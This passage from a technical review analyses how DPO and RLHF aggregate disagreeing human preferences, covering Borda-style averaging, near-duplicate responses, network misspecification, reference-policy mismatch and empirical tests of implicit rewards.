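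The order of the options could change in 306 of 1,519 questions (20%), and the top option could change in 136 (9%). The team measured each departure by total variation distance, the share of the sampling probability that must move between options. In half of the cases where a change was possible, a distance of less than 0.23 was enough.

One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Under uniform sampling, the third option ranked first overall, although each political group ranked it second or third. Moving 0.2 of the sampling probability made a different option rank first.

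Shirali and colleagues call the required changes modest, but with four options, a distance of 0.23 could mean raising one option's share from 25% to 48%. They also searched for the most damaging change rather than a typical one. In 80% of the questions, no sampling distribution that gave every option some probability would have changed the order. One likely reason is that the groups often answered similarly.

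The figures don't transfer directly to chatbots. Survey respondents didn't compare pairs of options, so the pairwise probabilities depend on assuming that each political group follows the Bradley–Terry model. Three political groups also capture only part of the disagreement in a population, and a finer division might reveal more reversals. But the surveys' options were points on a scale of likelihood, which are an odd substitute for rival answers to a request.

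### Near-duplicate responses

A language model asked for the same thing many times tends to repeat a few ideas in different words. If one idea appears in twice as many wordings as another, it makes up twice as much of μ. Voting theorists have studied the equivalent problem in elections since the 1980s. Their criterion, independence of clones, requires that adding a copy of one candidate not change which of the others wins, and Borda's rule violates it.

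Procaccia and colleagues show this failure with their three-group population. With poems A, B and C in the data, A has the highest average win probability. Adding an exact copy of C puts B first, because B usually beats C and that comparison now counts twice in its average. The table adds what DPO would produce at its optimum with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that writes each available text equally often.

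| Poem | Average win probability | With a copy of C | Share of policy's output | With a copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.53 | 0.51 | 72% | 24% |
| B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 22% | 64% |
| C | 0.47 | 0.48 | 6% | 13% (both copies) |

Adding the copy reduces A's share of the output by two thirds, even though it adds no information about anyone's taste. The effect is this large because β is small, since the averages move by only two or three percentage points.

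Developers can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to catch. Procaccia and colleagues therefore ask for robustness to approximate clones, which means that adding a response very close to an existing one should hardly change any reward. They represent each response y as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and set its weight w(y) to the fraction of the space that is nearer to y than to any other response in the data. They multiply the loss on each pair (y, y') by w(y) · w(y').

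In their illustration, the space is a square with responses at three corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response right beside one of the two heavier ones reduces that neighbour's weight to 0.025, while the new response gets 0.395. The other two weights drop only slightly, from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24. Training with this loss is provably robust to approximate clones, provided that people's rewards vary smoothly across the space.

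The same theorem holds for the weighted loss as for the ordinary one, with w in place of μ. The weighted loss orders responses by how often they beat a rival drawn according to the weights. The ranking still depends on a distribution over rivals, but that distribution now comes from the geometry of the space instead of the model that wrote the responses. Halpern and colleagues similarly note that developers no longer have to detect duplicates, but they have to decide when two responses count as close. This is an improvement if the geometry reflects meaning. If it reflects length or formatting, two answers with opposite content could share a weight because they look alike.

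The experimental evidence is a single case study. Procaccia and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and also play three types of annotator, who gave different weight to food, art and romance. With the ordinary loss, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward on the original dataset, but descriptions about art had the highest once the data included extra near-copies. With the weighted loss, the average rewards hardly changed. They built the dataset to expose the problem, and say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

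### Labels collected under different criteria

Hidden context can enter a dataset by design. For Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, annotators judged some pairs of responses by which was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. A reward model trained on both kinds of pair has no input that records which criterion applied.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness data, one on the harmlessness data and one on both. They tested all three on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with one safe and one harmful response. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher 52% of the time, the harmlessness model 4% and the combined model 25%. On ordinary requests, the combined model identified the more helpful response 68% of the time, against 73% for the helpfulness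 model.

They attribute the 25% to Borda-style averaging between the two criteria. That explanation is plausible but goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that every pair could receive a label under either criterion. Here each pair had a label under only one criterion, so the result also depends on how the network generalised from one set of pairs to the other.

Their remedy is to predict a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. A response that is helpful but harmful should get a wide distribution, because it scores well on one criterion and badly on the other. When they ranked responses by the bottom 1% of the distribution, the better of their two versions put the harmful answer first 13% of the time and was 66% accurate on helpfulness. Such a model carries more information than DPO's implicit reward, but in the tests on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 described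 earlier, models of this type did not reliably detect which pairs people disagreed about.

### Shared values and dominant groups

Averaging preserves preferences that everyone shares. If everyone prefers y to y', then y does at least as well as y' against every other response and better against y' itself, so it has a higher average win probability and a higher reward. This may not hold if the network can't give each response its own reward. Lin and Brown (2026) apply the idea to safety in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*. If people want different things but all consider unsafe behaviour worse than any failure to get what they want, a reward learned from their pooled comparisons ranks every safe course of action above every unsafe one.

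Where people disagree, a large enough group can determine the whole order. Suppose everyone chooses consistently among n responses under uniform sampling, and one group makes up a share s of the labels. If the group ranks y above y' with k responses in between, its members give y an advantage of k + 1 wins. Everyone else can offset this by at most n − 1 wins each. The group's order therefore prevails on that pair whenever

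s > (n − 1) / (n + k)

and if this holds for every disputed pair, the fitted reward ranks all the responses exactly as the group does. Lin and Brown prove this, and it sounds worse for minorities than it usually is. For neighbours in the group's ranking k is zero, so the threshold is two thirds with three responses and 99% with a hundred. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, however, and a smaller group may dominate if its opponents disagree among themselves.

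They also trained reward models on simulated control tasks in which people with one goal supplied ten times as much data as the others. The models ranked safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but among equally safe behaviours, they gave higher rewards to those that suited the majority's goal than to those that suited the minority's.

### The defence of broadly acceptable answers

Suppose 60% of readers rank three poems A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A. A is the majority's favourite, but 40% of readers put it last. B is everyone's first or second choice. Under uniform sampling, B has an average win probability of 0.63 and A has 0.57, so DPO gives B the higher reward. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the trained policy writes B about 95% of the time.

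This fails as an estimate of p*, since the model implies that 42% of readers prefer A to B when 60% do. But it is easy to defend as a choice of poem for a mixed audience. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring breadth of acceptability, because it tends to pick the compromise that no large group strongly dislikes and to mark down polarising responses. The developer of a chatbot that responds to everyone in the same way may want that kind of compromise.

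Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when each person chooses consistently, the Borda score of a response is the average, over people, of the share of sampled responses that each person likes less. Each person contributes a percentile, so caring more intensely gives nobody more influence. That protects the majority from a few people with extreme views, but it also hides strong needs. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly well-off students, who would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income applicants. The chatbot stops mentioning the grant, which greatly harms the few who needed to know about it. When there are only two responses, the Borda score ranks them by majority vote. Averaging people's rewards would make intensity count, but whether it should count is a question about what the model ought to learn.

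Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader of summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium length. DPO ranks the compromise, medium, first, though two thirds of readers would much rather have something else. This example is a weaker objection to DPO than it seems, because medium also wins a bare majority, 50.3%, against each alternative, so a simple vote would choose it too. DPO would also favour medium only slightly. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, it would write medium summaries 36% of the time and each of the others 32%.

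Compromise also depends on annotators labelling honestly, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda's rule gives them a reason not to. If the 60% who favour poem A pretended to like B least, B's average would fall to 0.43 and A would come first.

The defence is most convincing when μ is the reference policy. The average win probability is then the chance that a user would prefer this response to the old model's, which is a sensible thing to maximise. When the alternatives come from a public dataset of other models' responses, the average is taken over comparisons that no user of the new model will face.

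## What changes with a finite network and an imperfect reference model

DPO orders responses by average win probability, and recovers p* in a Bradley–Terry population, only if the policy can set each response's probability independently of the others. A language model can't do this because there are vastly more possible texts than its billions of parameters, and making one text more probable also shifts the probabilities of others. So even with unlimited labels from a population that fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the policy with the lowest DPO loss may imply the wrong preference probabilities.

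### The nearest reward a network can express

Each setting of a network's parameters gives a policy, and each policy has an implicit reward for every response. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study the set of all implicit rewards that a network can produce. A policy with a separate parameter for each response can produce any reward, up to an added constant for each prompt. A network with far fewer parameters than responses can produce only a small fraction of the possible rewards, and the true reward is usually not among them.

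DPO then settles on the nearest reward in the set. The expected log loss on a pair is the entropy of the label, which the policy can't change, plus the KL divergence between the true preference probability and the implied one, q_π. If n(y, y') is the number of times annotators compare y with y', DPO minimises

Σ n(y, y') · KL( p*(y ≻ y') ‖ q_π(y ≻ y') )

If the implicit reward can match the true reward, the error on every pair can be zero, and how often annotators compare each pair doesn't matter. If it can't, reducing the error on one pair can increase the error on another, and the pairs compared most often have the most influence.

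The paper's example has three responses and a single parameter, θ. Suppose poem A has a true reward of 2, poem B of 1 and poem C of 0, so that 73% of people prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C and 88% prefer A to C. The reference policy writes each poem equally often, and the trained policy has the form

π_θ(A, B, C) ∝ ( e^θ, e^(−θ), 1 )

This policy can make B more probable than C only by making A less probable than C. Suppose the dataset contains 50 comparisons of B with C but only 5 of A with B and 5 of A with C. Training on the larger group pushes B's probability above C's, and so pushes A's below C's.

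| Method and comparisons | Writes A | Writes B | Writes C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, 10 comparisons of each pair | 48% | 21% | 31% | 1.17 |
| DPO, mostly B against C | 21% | 47% | 32% | 0.90 |
| IPO, mostly B against C | 30% | 37% | 33% | 0.97 |
| AuxDPO (the proposed fix), mostly B against C | 51% | 19% | 30% | 1.20 |

With the unbalanced data, DPO makes the best poem the least probable and lowers the average reward below the untrained model's. The implied preference probabilities are also wrong, at 31% for A over B and 40% for A over C. These figures match the exact solution at β = 1. At β = 0.1 the implied probabilities are the same, but the policy produces B 98% of the time and A less than 0.1% of the time. The order of A and B reverses once annotators compare B with C more than about 3.65 times as often as each of the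 other pairs.

The calculation uses exact preference probabilities and the exact minimum, so neither noisy labels nor a poor optimiser causes this failure. The example also satisfies the global coverage condition of Song and colleagues, with C = 3, so coverage doesn't prevent the failure. RLHF with an accurate reward model could not lower the average reward below the reference model's, because the policy could always stay at the reference.

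However, most of the difference between DPO and RLHF in this example comes from the unbalanced counts. If both responses are sampled independently from the reference policy, β is large, and the reward gaps are small, the two methods give nearly the same θ. The example is therefore most relevant to reused datasets, where the mix of pairs may be unrelated to what the reference policy generates.

### What AuxDPO recovers

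AuxDPO gives each recorded response an auxiliary number, δ(y), and adds it to the implicit reward during training. If δ could take any value, it could explain all the labels by itself and the policy would learn nothing. Gopalan and colleagues therefore restrict δ to values that have no effect on the direction in which RLHF would move the network. For a single prompt, the restriction is

Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · δ(y) · ∇log π_ref(y | x) = 0

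where the gradient is with respect to the network's parameters.

In the three-poem example, this means A and B must have the same δ. The true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 then split into implicit rewards of 0.5, −0.5 and 0 and auxiliary values of 1.5, 1.5 and 0. Their sums fit every pair exactly, so it no longer matters which pairs annotators compare most often.

But the policy's implicit rewards alone, without δ, still don't recover p*. They give the correct 73% for A over B, but 62% instead of 88% for A over C, and 38% instead of 73% for B over C. AuxDPO brings the policy closer to RLHF's solution by moving part of the preference information out of the policy. It reaches that solution only approximately, because the proof assumes a large β. At β = 1, the best policy of this form under the RLHF objective would write A 66% of the time, compared with 51% for AuxDPO's policy.

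After training on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. It scored 25.4% before training, 27.1% with DPO and 31.7% with IPO. After training on questions from MMLU-Pro itself, AuxDPO scored 52.0% and DPO 46.6%. AuxDPO used about 82 GiB of memory on most of the graphics processors, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

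The theory may not explain these gains. An 8-billion-parameter network has many more parameters than UltraFeedback has responses. If the gradients for the recorded responses are linearly independent, only δ = 0 satisfies the restriction exactly over the dataset, and AuxDPO becomes DPO. For large models, the implementation replaces the restriction with a penalty on each batch and adds a term that keeps δ away from zero. The gains may come from those changes. Questions with one correct answer also can't test whether a model recovers a divided population's preferences.

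### When RLHF does better than DPO, and when it does worse

A separate reward model is also a finite network, so it too can represent only some rewards. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO according to which network is too small. It scores each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty, and assumes that the population's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The next table gives its results for unlimited data and exact optimisation.

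| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy network express the optimal policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good as DPO, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good as RLHF, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either may do better |

The three-poem example belongs in the second row. A reward model with a free score for each poem would learn 2, 1 and 0 whatever the counts, and RLHF would then find the best available θ. In the third row, DPO has the advantage because it can reach the right policy directly, while RLHF optimises its policy against a distorted reward.

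Online DPO, in which the current policy helps supply the responses for comparison, doesn't always make up for a policy network that is too small. Shi and colleagues give an example where online DPO still does worse than RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its updates resemble RLHF's. When the policy and reward networks are both too small but can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well. Online DPO can outperform both in that case because its comparisons concentrate on the responses the policy currently produces.

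In practice, the reward model is often smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite a 6-billion-parameter reward model that was used to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. But the policy's task is also harder. A reward model can score a poem once it is finished, while a policy has to generate it one token at a time. The right probability for the first token depends on the rewards of all the poems that could follow and on how likely the reference policy is to write each of them. A policy network can therefore be too small even when a reward model of the same size is adequate.

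The same difference affects how much data each method needs. Shi and colleagues analyse a task in which the policy writes two tokens and the reward for the first depends on only k of d features. A reward model trained on n comparisons, with a penalty that favours few non-zero weights, has a squared error in reward differences of at most about √(k log d / n). DPO's error is at least of order d/n, because the policy's target combines the reward with the reference policy's behaviour and so depends on many more features.

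RLHF has this advantage only when data are limited. Ignoring constants, the first expression is smaller than the second when n is below d²/(k log d), which is about 1.1 million comparisons if d is 10,000 and k is 10. Ordinary reward models also don't use that kind of penalty, so the theorem shows what separate reward learning can gain from a simple reward rather than what it usually gains.

The experiments used GPT-2-large, with 774 million parameters, and another model as the source of true rewards. The weak policy had the first half of its layers frozen, and the weak reward model had only its last block and output layer trained. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, separate reward models also learned preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit rewards did, an advantage that appeared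 as the data became scarcer. The results agree with the theory, though the models are small.

### When everyone prefers the response that ranks last

If each response can have its own reward, a response that everyone prefers to another also gets the higher reward. Voting theorists call this property Pareto optimality, or unanimity. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) showed that Bradley–Terry reward learning can violate basic requirements like this one when the reward must be linear, meaning a weighted sum of a response's features. This can happen even when each person's own preferences are linear in the same features.

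*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) reduces the counterexample to four responses. For poems with two features, humour and warmth, the construction gives the following rewards under the logistic loss.

| Poem | Humour | Warmth | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1.52 | −2.04 | 0.53 |
| D | 1.88 | −2.75 | 0.87 |

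Two thirds of readers judge by humour alone and rank the poems D-C-A-B. The other third judge by warmth alone and rank them A-B-C-D. Everyone prefers A to B, but A has the lowest reward.

The readers split two to one on the other five pairs, and the reward has only two weights to fit all six pairs. The best fit gives humour a weight of about −0.94 and warmth about −0.96, although nobody dislikes either quality. A and B are so similar that their comparison hardly affects the weights.

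For these four poems the harm is slight. The model implies that 49.95% of people prefer A to B, and at β = 0.1 a policy with these implicit rewards would lower the odds of A against B by only 2%. The harm could be greater for new responses. A poem with a score of 2 on both humour and warmth would be every reader's favourite, but its fitted reward would be −3.8, and the model would imply that 98% of people prefer B to it.

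Larger models don't remove the problem in principle. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree d, some set of d(d + 1) + 2 responses produces the same failure (112 responses for degree 10). A similar result holds for neural networks with one hidden layer, where the number of responses grows with the cube of the layer's width. Both results cover a broad class of convex losses, including those of DPO and IPO. No fixed size is therefore safe for every dataset, but the datasets in the proofs are carefully constructed, and a larger network could fit any one of them correctly. The theorems don't establish how often real preference data produce such failures.

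Hollender and Kraiczy are mainly interested in training where the "voters" are written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, instead of people. Three principles agree unanimously more often than thousands of annotators do, so it matters more if the reward contradicts a unanimous preference. They propose changing the data and keeping the loss. Under some further assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the differences between compared responses have equal lengths and point in all directions equally often, though it may still contradict majority preferences.

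### Does the equivalence need a good reference policy?

A reference policy that strongly favours the wrong responses is a separate problem, because even the optimal policy may then favour the less popular response. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if the optimal policy favours the preferred response. This contradicts Azar and colleagues' Proposition 4, under which the two methods share an optimum whichever response that policy favours. Shi and colleagues also find that both methods reach the optimum without this condition when the networks are large enough.

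Azar and colleagues are right about the optima. The second half of Yang and colleagues' proof has the flaw already noted, but the first half shows, without needing their condition, that RLHF's optimum minimises the DPO loss. Yang and colleagues also accept in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO works whichever response the optimal policy favours.

Their complaint about alignment is compatible with Proposition 4. They call a policy aligned only if it gives the preferred response the higher raw probability, and the optimum that DPO and RLHF share may not do so.

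Such failures may be common. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues found that their condition failed for 45.5% of training pairs. The reference policy's log-odds for the winner had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the average correction from the reward, the reward gap divided by β, was only 0.20. That implies a reward gap of 0.02, or a preference probability of 50.5%, so their rewards are probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale. A more realistic gap would lower the failure rate, but not by much. If 80% of people preferred each winner, the correction would be 13.9, and the condition would still fail for more than a third of pairs, assuming the log-odds are roughly normal and centred on zero.

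If the reference model gives the winner log-odds of −46.7 against the loser and β = 0.1, a DPO policy can make the winner more probable only by implying that over 99% of people prefer it. If 80% of people prefer the winner, a policy that recovers p* must therefore leave the loser more probable. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also describes a tension in DPO's reliance on a reference policy.

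Yang and colleagues' remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds γ times the average of log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) to the RLHF objective. They turn this into a loss by subtracting a target from DPO's margin m:

L_CPO(π) = −E[ log σ( m(y_w, y_l) − γ · ( 1/π_ref(y_w | x) + 1/π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

This resembles SimPO's target margin, except that the target varies by pair and is larger for improbable responses. Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough γ makes every winner more probable than its loser, but the proof assumes each pair has a fixed winner. For the goldfish poems, their formula gives a minimum γ of 0.073. If the 20% of labels that favour B also enter the loss, the policy writes A only 45% of the time at that value, and γ must reach about 0.094 before A becomes more probable than B.

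The formula is also hard to apply literally to long texts. If each token of a 100-token response has a probability of one half, the response's probability is about 10^(−30), and its reciprocal would be far larger than any realistic margin. Yang and colleagues report using γ = 0.25, so their code presumably rescales these terms, and the theorem doesn't directly cover the rescaled version.

CPO nevertheless performed much better than DPO with bad reference policies. Yang and colleagues made three such policies by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained on the remaining pairs. CPO's length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%, against 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0% for DPO. In a separate test with the ordinary reference policy, a simpler fix, which treats the reference policy as neutral whenever it gives the losing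 response a higher probability than the winning one, had a length-adjusted win rate of 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO. A developer who mainly wants the winning responses to become more probable has some reason to prefer CPO, despite its inflated margins.

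## What trained models show

Most tests of trained models check only whether the model ranks the winning response above the losing one. Researchers compare either the responses' raw probabilities or their implicit rewards, and the two methods give very different results. Tests of the implied preference probability are much rarer.

### Ranking by raw probability

In the best-known measurements, from 2024, Chen, Malladi and colleagues computed the ranking accuracy of open models on six preference datasets, using 1,000 examples from each. Most preference-tuned models scored below 60%. They looked most closely at AlpacaFarm's validation set, which records four people's votes on each pair. The table gives their results without ties. The per-token columns use the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities instead of the response's probability, which removes much of the effect of length.

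| Model | Ranking accuracy | Idealised (median) | Ranking accuracy, per token | Idealised, per token (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tülu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

All four models score below chance (50%) when they rank these pairs by raw probability, and preference training seems to have made almost no difference. Zephyr's ranking accuracy was 41.5% before DPO and 42.1% after it. GPT-2, a much smaller model with no preference training, scored 40.2%.

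Length explains part of this. Longer texts are less probable, and people tend to choose longer answers, so the winning response often starts out much less probable than the losing one. In one record from Anthropic's helpfulness data, the winning response is a long paragraph on how to choose a VPN service and the losing one is "You're welcome." The reference policy, a fine-tuned Pythia model, made the short reply about 10^199 times as probable. That ratio is a poor guide to what the model tends to write, because the paragraph could be worded in countless other ways. Per-token averages reduce the effect of length, but as Chen and colleagues note, it is unclear how to sample from a distribution defined by such averages, so they don't describe the model's output either.

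The idealised columns estimate the accuracy that perfect training would achieve. For each pair, the team treated the share of the four votes as p* and used the identity that gives the optimal policy's odds from p* and the reference policy's odds. The idealised accuracy is the share of pairs in which the optimal policy's odds favour the winner. Since the team didn't know every model's β, they tried five values from 0.01 to 10. A larger β moves the odds less, so the median accuracy is the result at β = 1. The models' actual accuracies are 19 to 59 percentage points below the medians.

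These idealised values look too high. At β = 1, a three-to-one vote multiplies the reference odds by only 3. A unanimous vote multiplies them by 1,000, because the team set the loser's share to 0.001 to avoid dividing by zero. For texts of dozens of tokens, the reference odds are often many powers of ten to one, so factors of this size shouldn't raise ranking accuracy from about 42% to 99%. The per-token values greatly exaggerate what training could do, because they apply the full factor to the average log-probability per token. The identity applies to whole responses, and a change in the log-probability of a 100-token response changes its per-token average by only a hundredth as much. These problems make the size of the gap doubtful but don't affect the observed accuracies.

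### Why the loss can fall without changing the order

The team's own training runs on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B provide stronger evidence that DPO seldom corrects a wrong ranking. At its lowest validation loss, the Pythia model correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference policy had ranked wrongly. DPO had mostly widened the margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

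A short theorem explains how this can happen. Let c be the log of the loser's probability divided by the winner's under the reference policy. The DPO loss on the record is

−log σ( β · ( log( π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x) ) + c ) )

The winner becomes at least as probable as the loser exactly when the loss on that record falls to −log σ(βc). Every record starts with a loss of 0.69. If the reference policy favours the wrong poem by nine to one and β is 0.1, a loss of 0.59 is enough to correct the order. If c is 46.7, the typical size that Yang and colleagues measured on their training pairs, the loss must fall to 0.009. Training can reduce the average loss considerably while the loss on badly ranked pairs stays well above that figure. On the VPN record, the loss rose to 3.05.

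Low ranking accuracy is a failure if the policy is meant to write popular responses more often than unpopular ones, but it isn't evidence that the implied preference probabilities are wrong. The policy that correctly implied 80% for the goldfish poems at β = 1 would also fail the ranking test.

Ranking accuracy also does not reliably predict win rate. Chen and colleagues followed a Pythia model through DPO training and had GPT-4 judge 500 of its responses at successive stages. At first, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still going down. The team suspects that pushing the margins on recorded pairs too far damages the writing ability a model acquires in pretraining. When they varied the weight of the reference policy in the loss, the two measures moved together only if that weight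 was high.

### Implicit rewards against explicit reward models

Defenders of DPO can reply that its guarantee concerns implicit rewards, and Chen and colleagues themselves distinguish reward accuracy from ranking accuracy. The natural comparison is with an explicit reward model, the same language model with a linear layer that outputs a score. Both can learn from the same pairs with the same logistic loss, so they differ only in how they compute the reward.

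In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained implicit and explicit reward models on three datasets, using Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B with three random seeds each, and measured how often each reward identified the preferred response. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On pairs from five other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

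That difference affected later training. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative DPO on Gemma-2B, in which a reward model is used to pick winners and losers from the policy's own new responses. Ordinary DPO had already raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval from 5.9% to 10.1%. The two further rounds raised it to 13.9% with the explicit reward model, but to only 11.1% with the implicit reward.

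In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) report a larger comparison with more mixed results. They trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback's general chat data or RewardMATH, a set of mathematical problems. Some tests changed only the surface of the text, for instance by paraphrasing the UltraFeedback responses or translating them into French or Spanish. Others used a new subject. The table shows how often each reward identified the winning response.

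| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Changed wording or language | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward was ten points better after the move from chat to mathematics and code, so it isn't worse under every kind of change. Lin and colleagues saw no such reversal, but most of their test sets were chat, questions and summaries. On held-out pairs from the training data, one study found no gap and the other found a gap of more than ten points on UltraFeedback. The studies' choice of models or training settings may explain the disagreement.

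Explicit reward models also score higher than implicit ones on newer benchmarks, although these comparisons are less controlled. On *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, the implicit reward of the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B averages 55.4. Skywork-Reward-V2, an explicit model built on the same Llama 3.1 8B, averages 68.0. The two models' training data differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the form of the reward alone.

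All these accuracies measure only whether the reward ranks the labelled winner higher, not the size of the majority that prefers it. An implied preference probability of 51% for the labelled winner counts as correct, just as 99% does. Disagreement between people also limits accuracy. If opinion splits 80:20 on every pair, a model that estimated every p* exactly would still match single labels only 80% of the time. GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's labels, so those rows of the table measure how well each reward predicts GPT-4's preferences.

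### Sensitivity to wording

Razin and colleagues trace the gap to the way each reward changes when a model learns from a pair. To keep the analysis tractable, they hold the network's internal representations fixed and train only the final layer. One training step then changes the explicit reward of a new response by an amount proportional to

⟨ h_new, h_winner − h_loser ⟩

where h is the network's internal representation of a prompt and response. If the new response resembles the winner more than the loser in this representation, its reward rises. Since such representations capture much of a text's meaning, a paraphrase of the winner usually benefits too.

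Training on one response changes the implicit reward of a new response by a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two tokens' contexts by a coefficient. The coefficient is positive when the tokens are the same, but it can be negative when they differ, especially if each token would have been likely in the other's place. This is because probabilities must add up to one. If training makes "Yes" more probable at the start of an answer, "Certainly" can become less probable, even though it means much the same.

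In an experiment with short opinions, researchers wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained models to prefer agreement. Explicit reward models and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had reversed the implicit preference for almost every paraphrase. The preference probability implied by such a model therefore depends on the exact wording. If 80% of people prefer one opinion to another, the model may imply a large majority for it in one wording and against it in another.

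The example is extreme because the training data contained only eight responses. On UltraFeedback, the implicit reward lost about four points when the wording or language changed, while the explicit model lost nine, though it started much higher.

Another explanation is that DPO has the harder task, because it must learn to write good answers while a reward model only has to recognise them. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper, argues this. It also reports that the DPO objective needs more network capacity to fit, and attributes slow learning to large vocabularies with many rare tokens. Razin and colleagues argue against the claim about task difficulty. They prove that an implicit reward can separate right answers from wrong ones while the policy's chance of writing a right answer grows by no more than a constant factor. They then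 trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit reward model's 98.0%, yet the policy never generated a correct route.

The workshop paper proposes removing the log-softmax, the step that turns the network's raw scores into log-probabilities. This remedy fits the wording explanation better than the difficulty explanation. In the simplified analysis above, the coefficient without that step would be one for identical tokens and zero for different ones, so training on "Yes" would no longer push "Certainly" down, though it wouldn't raise it either. However, the score would no longer be a ratio of probabilities, which DPO's link between reward and optimal policy depends on.

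Length can also distort either kind of reward. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) fit a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracted it from the reward. This raised the average RewardBench score of 33 reward models by 3.1 points. They use "calibration" to mean removing a bias. The method assumes that quality doesn't depend on length on average, so if a population does prefer shorter answers, the correction moves the implied preference probability away from p*.

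### A simulated population and random labels

Testing p* itself requires a population whose preferences are known, which Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) simulated in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They trained a reward model from Mistral-7B, treated its scores as the true rewards, and used the Bradley–Terry model to label pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. They then trained Pythia models on 4,700 prompts, some with DPO and some as explicit reward models. On validation pairs, the distribution of preference probabilities was closer to the true one for the explicit reward model than for DPO's implicit one.

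This experiment is close to ideal, and the population satisfies DPO's main assumption, but the result is hard to interpret. The formula that accompanies the comparison leaves β out of the implicit preference probability, although a later formula includes it. The policies used β = 0.05, so leaving it out would make every margin twenty times too large and turn an implied probability of 60% into 99.97%. If the plotted values follow the first formula, they greatly exaggerate the implicit model's error. The training settings may also have differed. According to the main text, both kinds of model used the same learning rate and batch size, but the appendix lists a learning rate ten times as high for the explicit model. Finally, a comparison of distributions can't show whether the probability for each individual pair is right.

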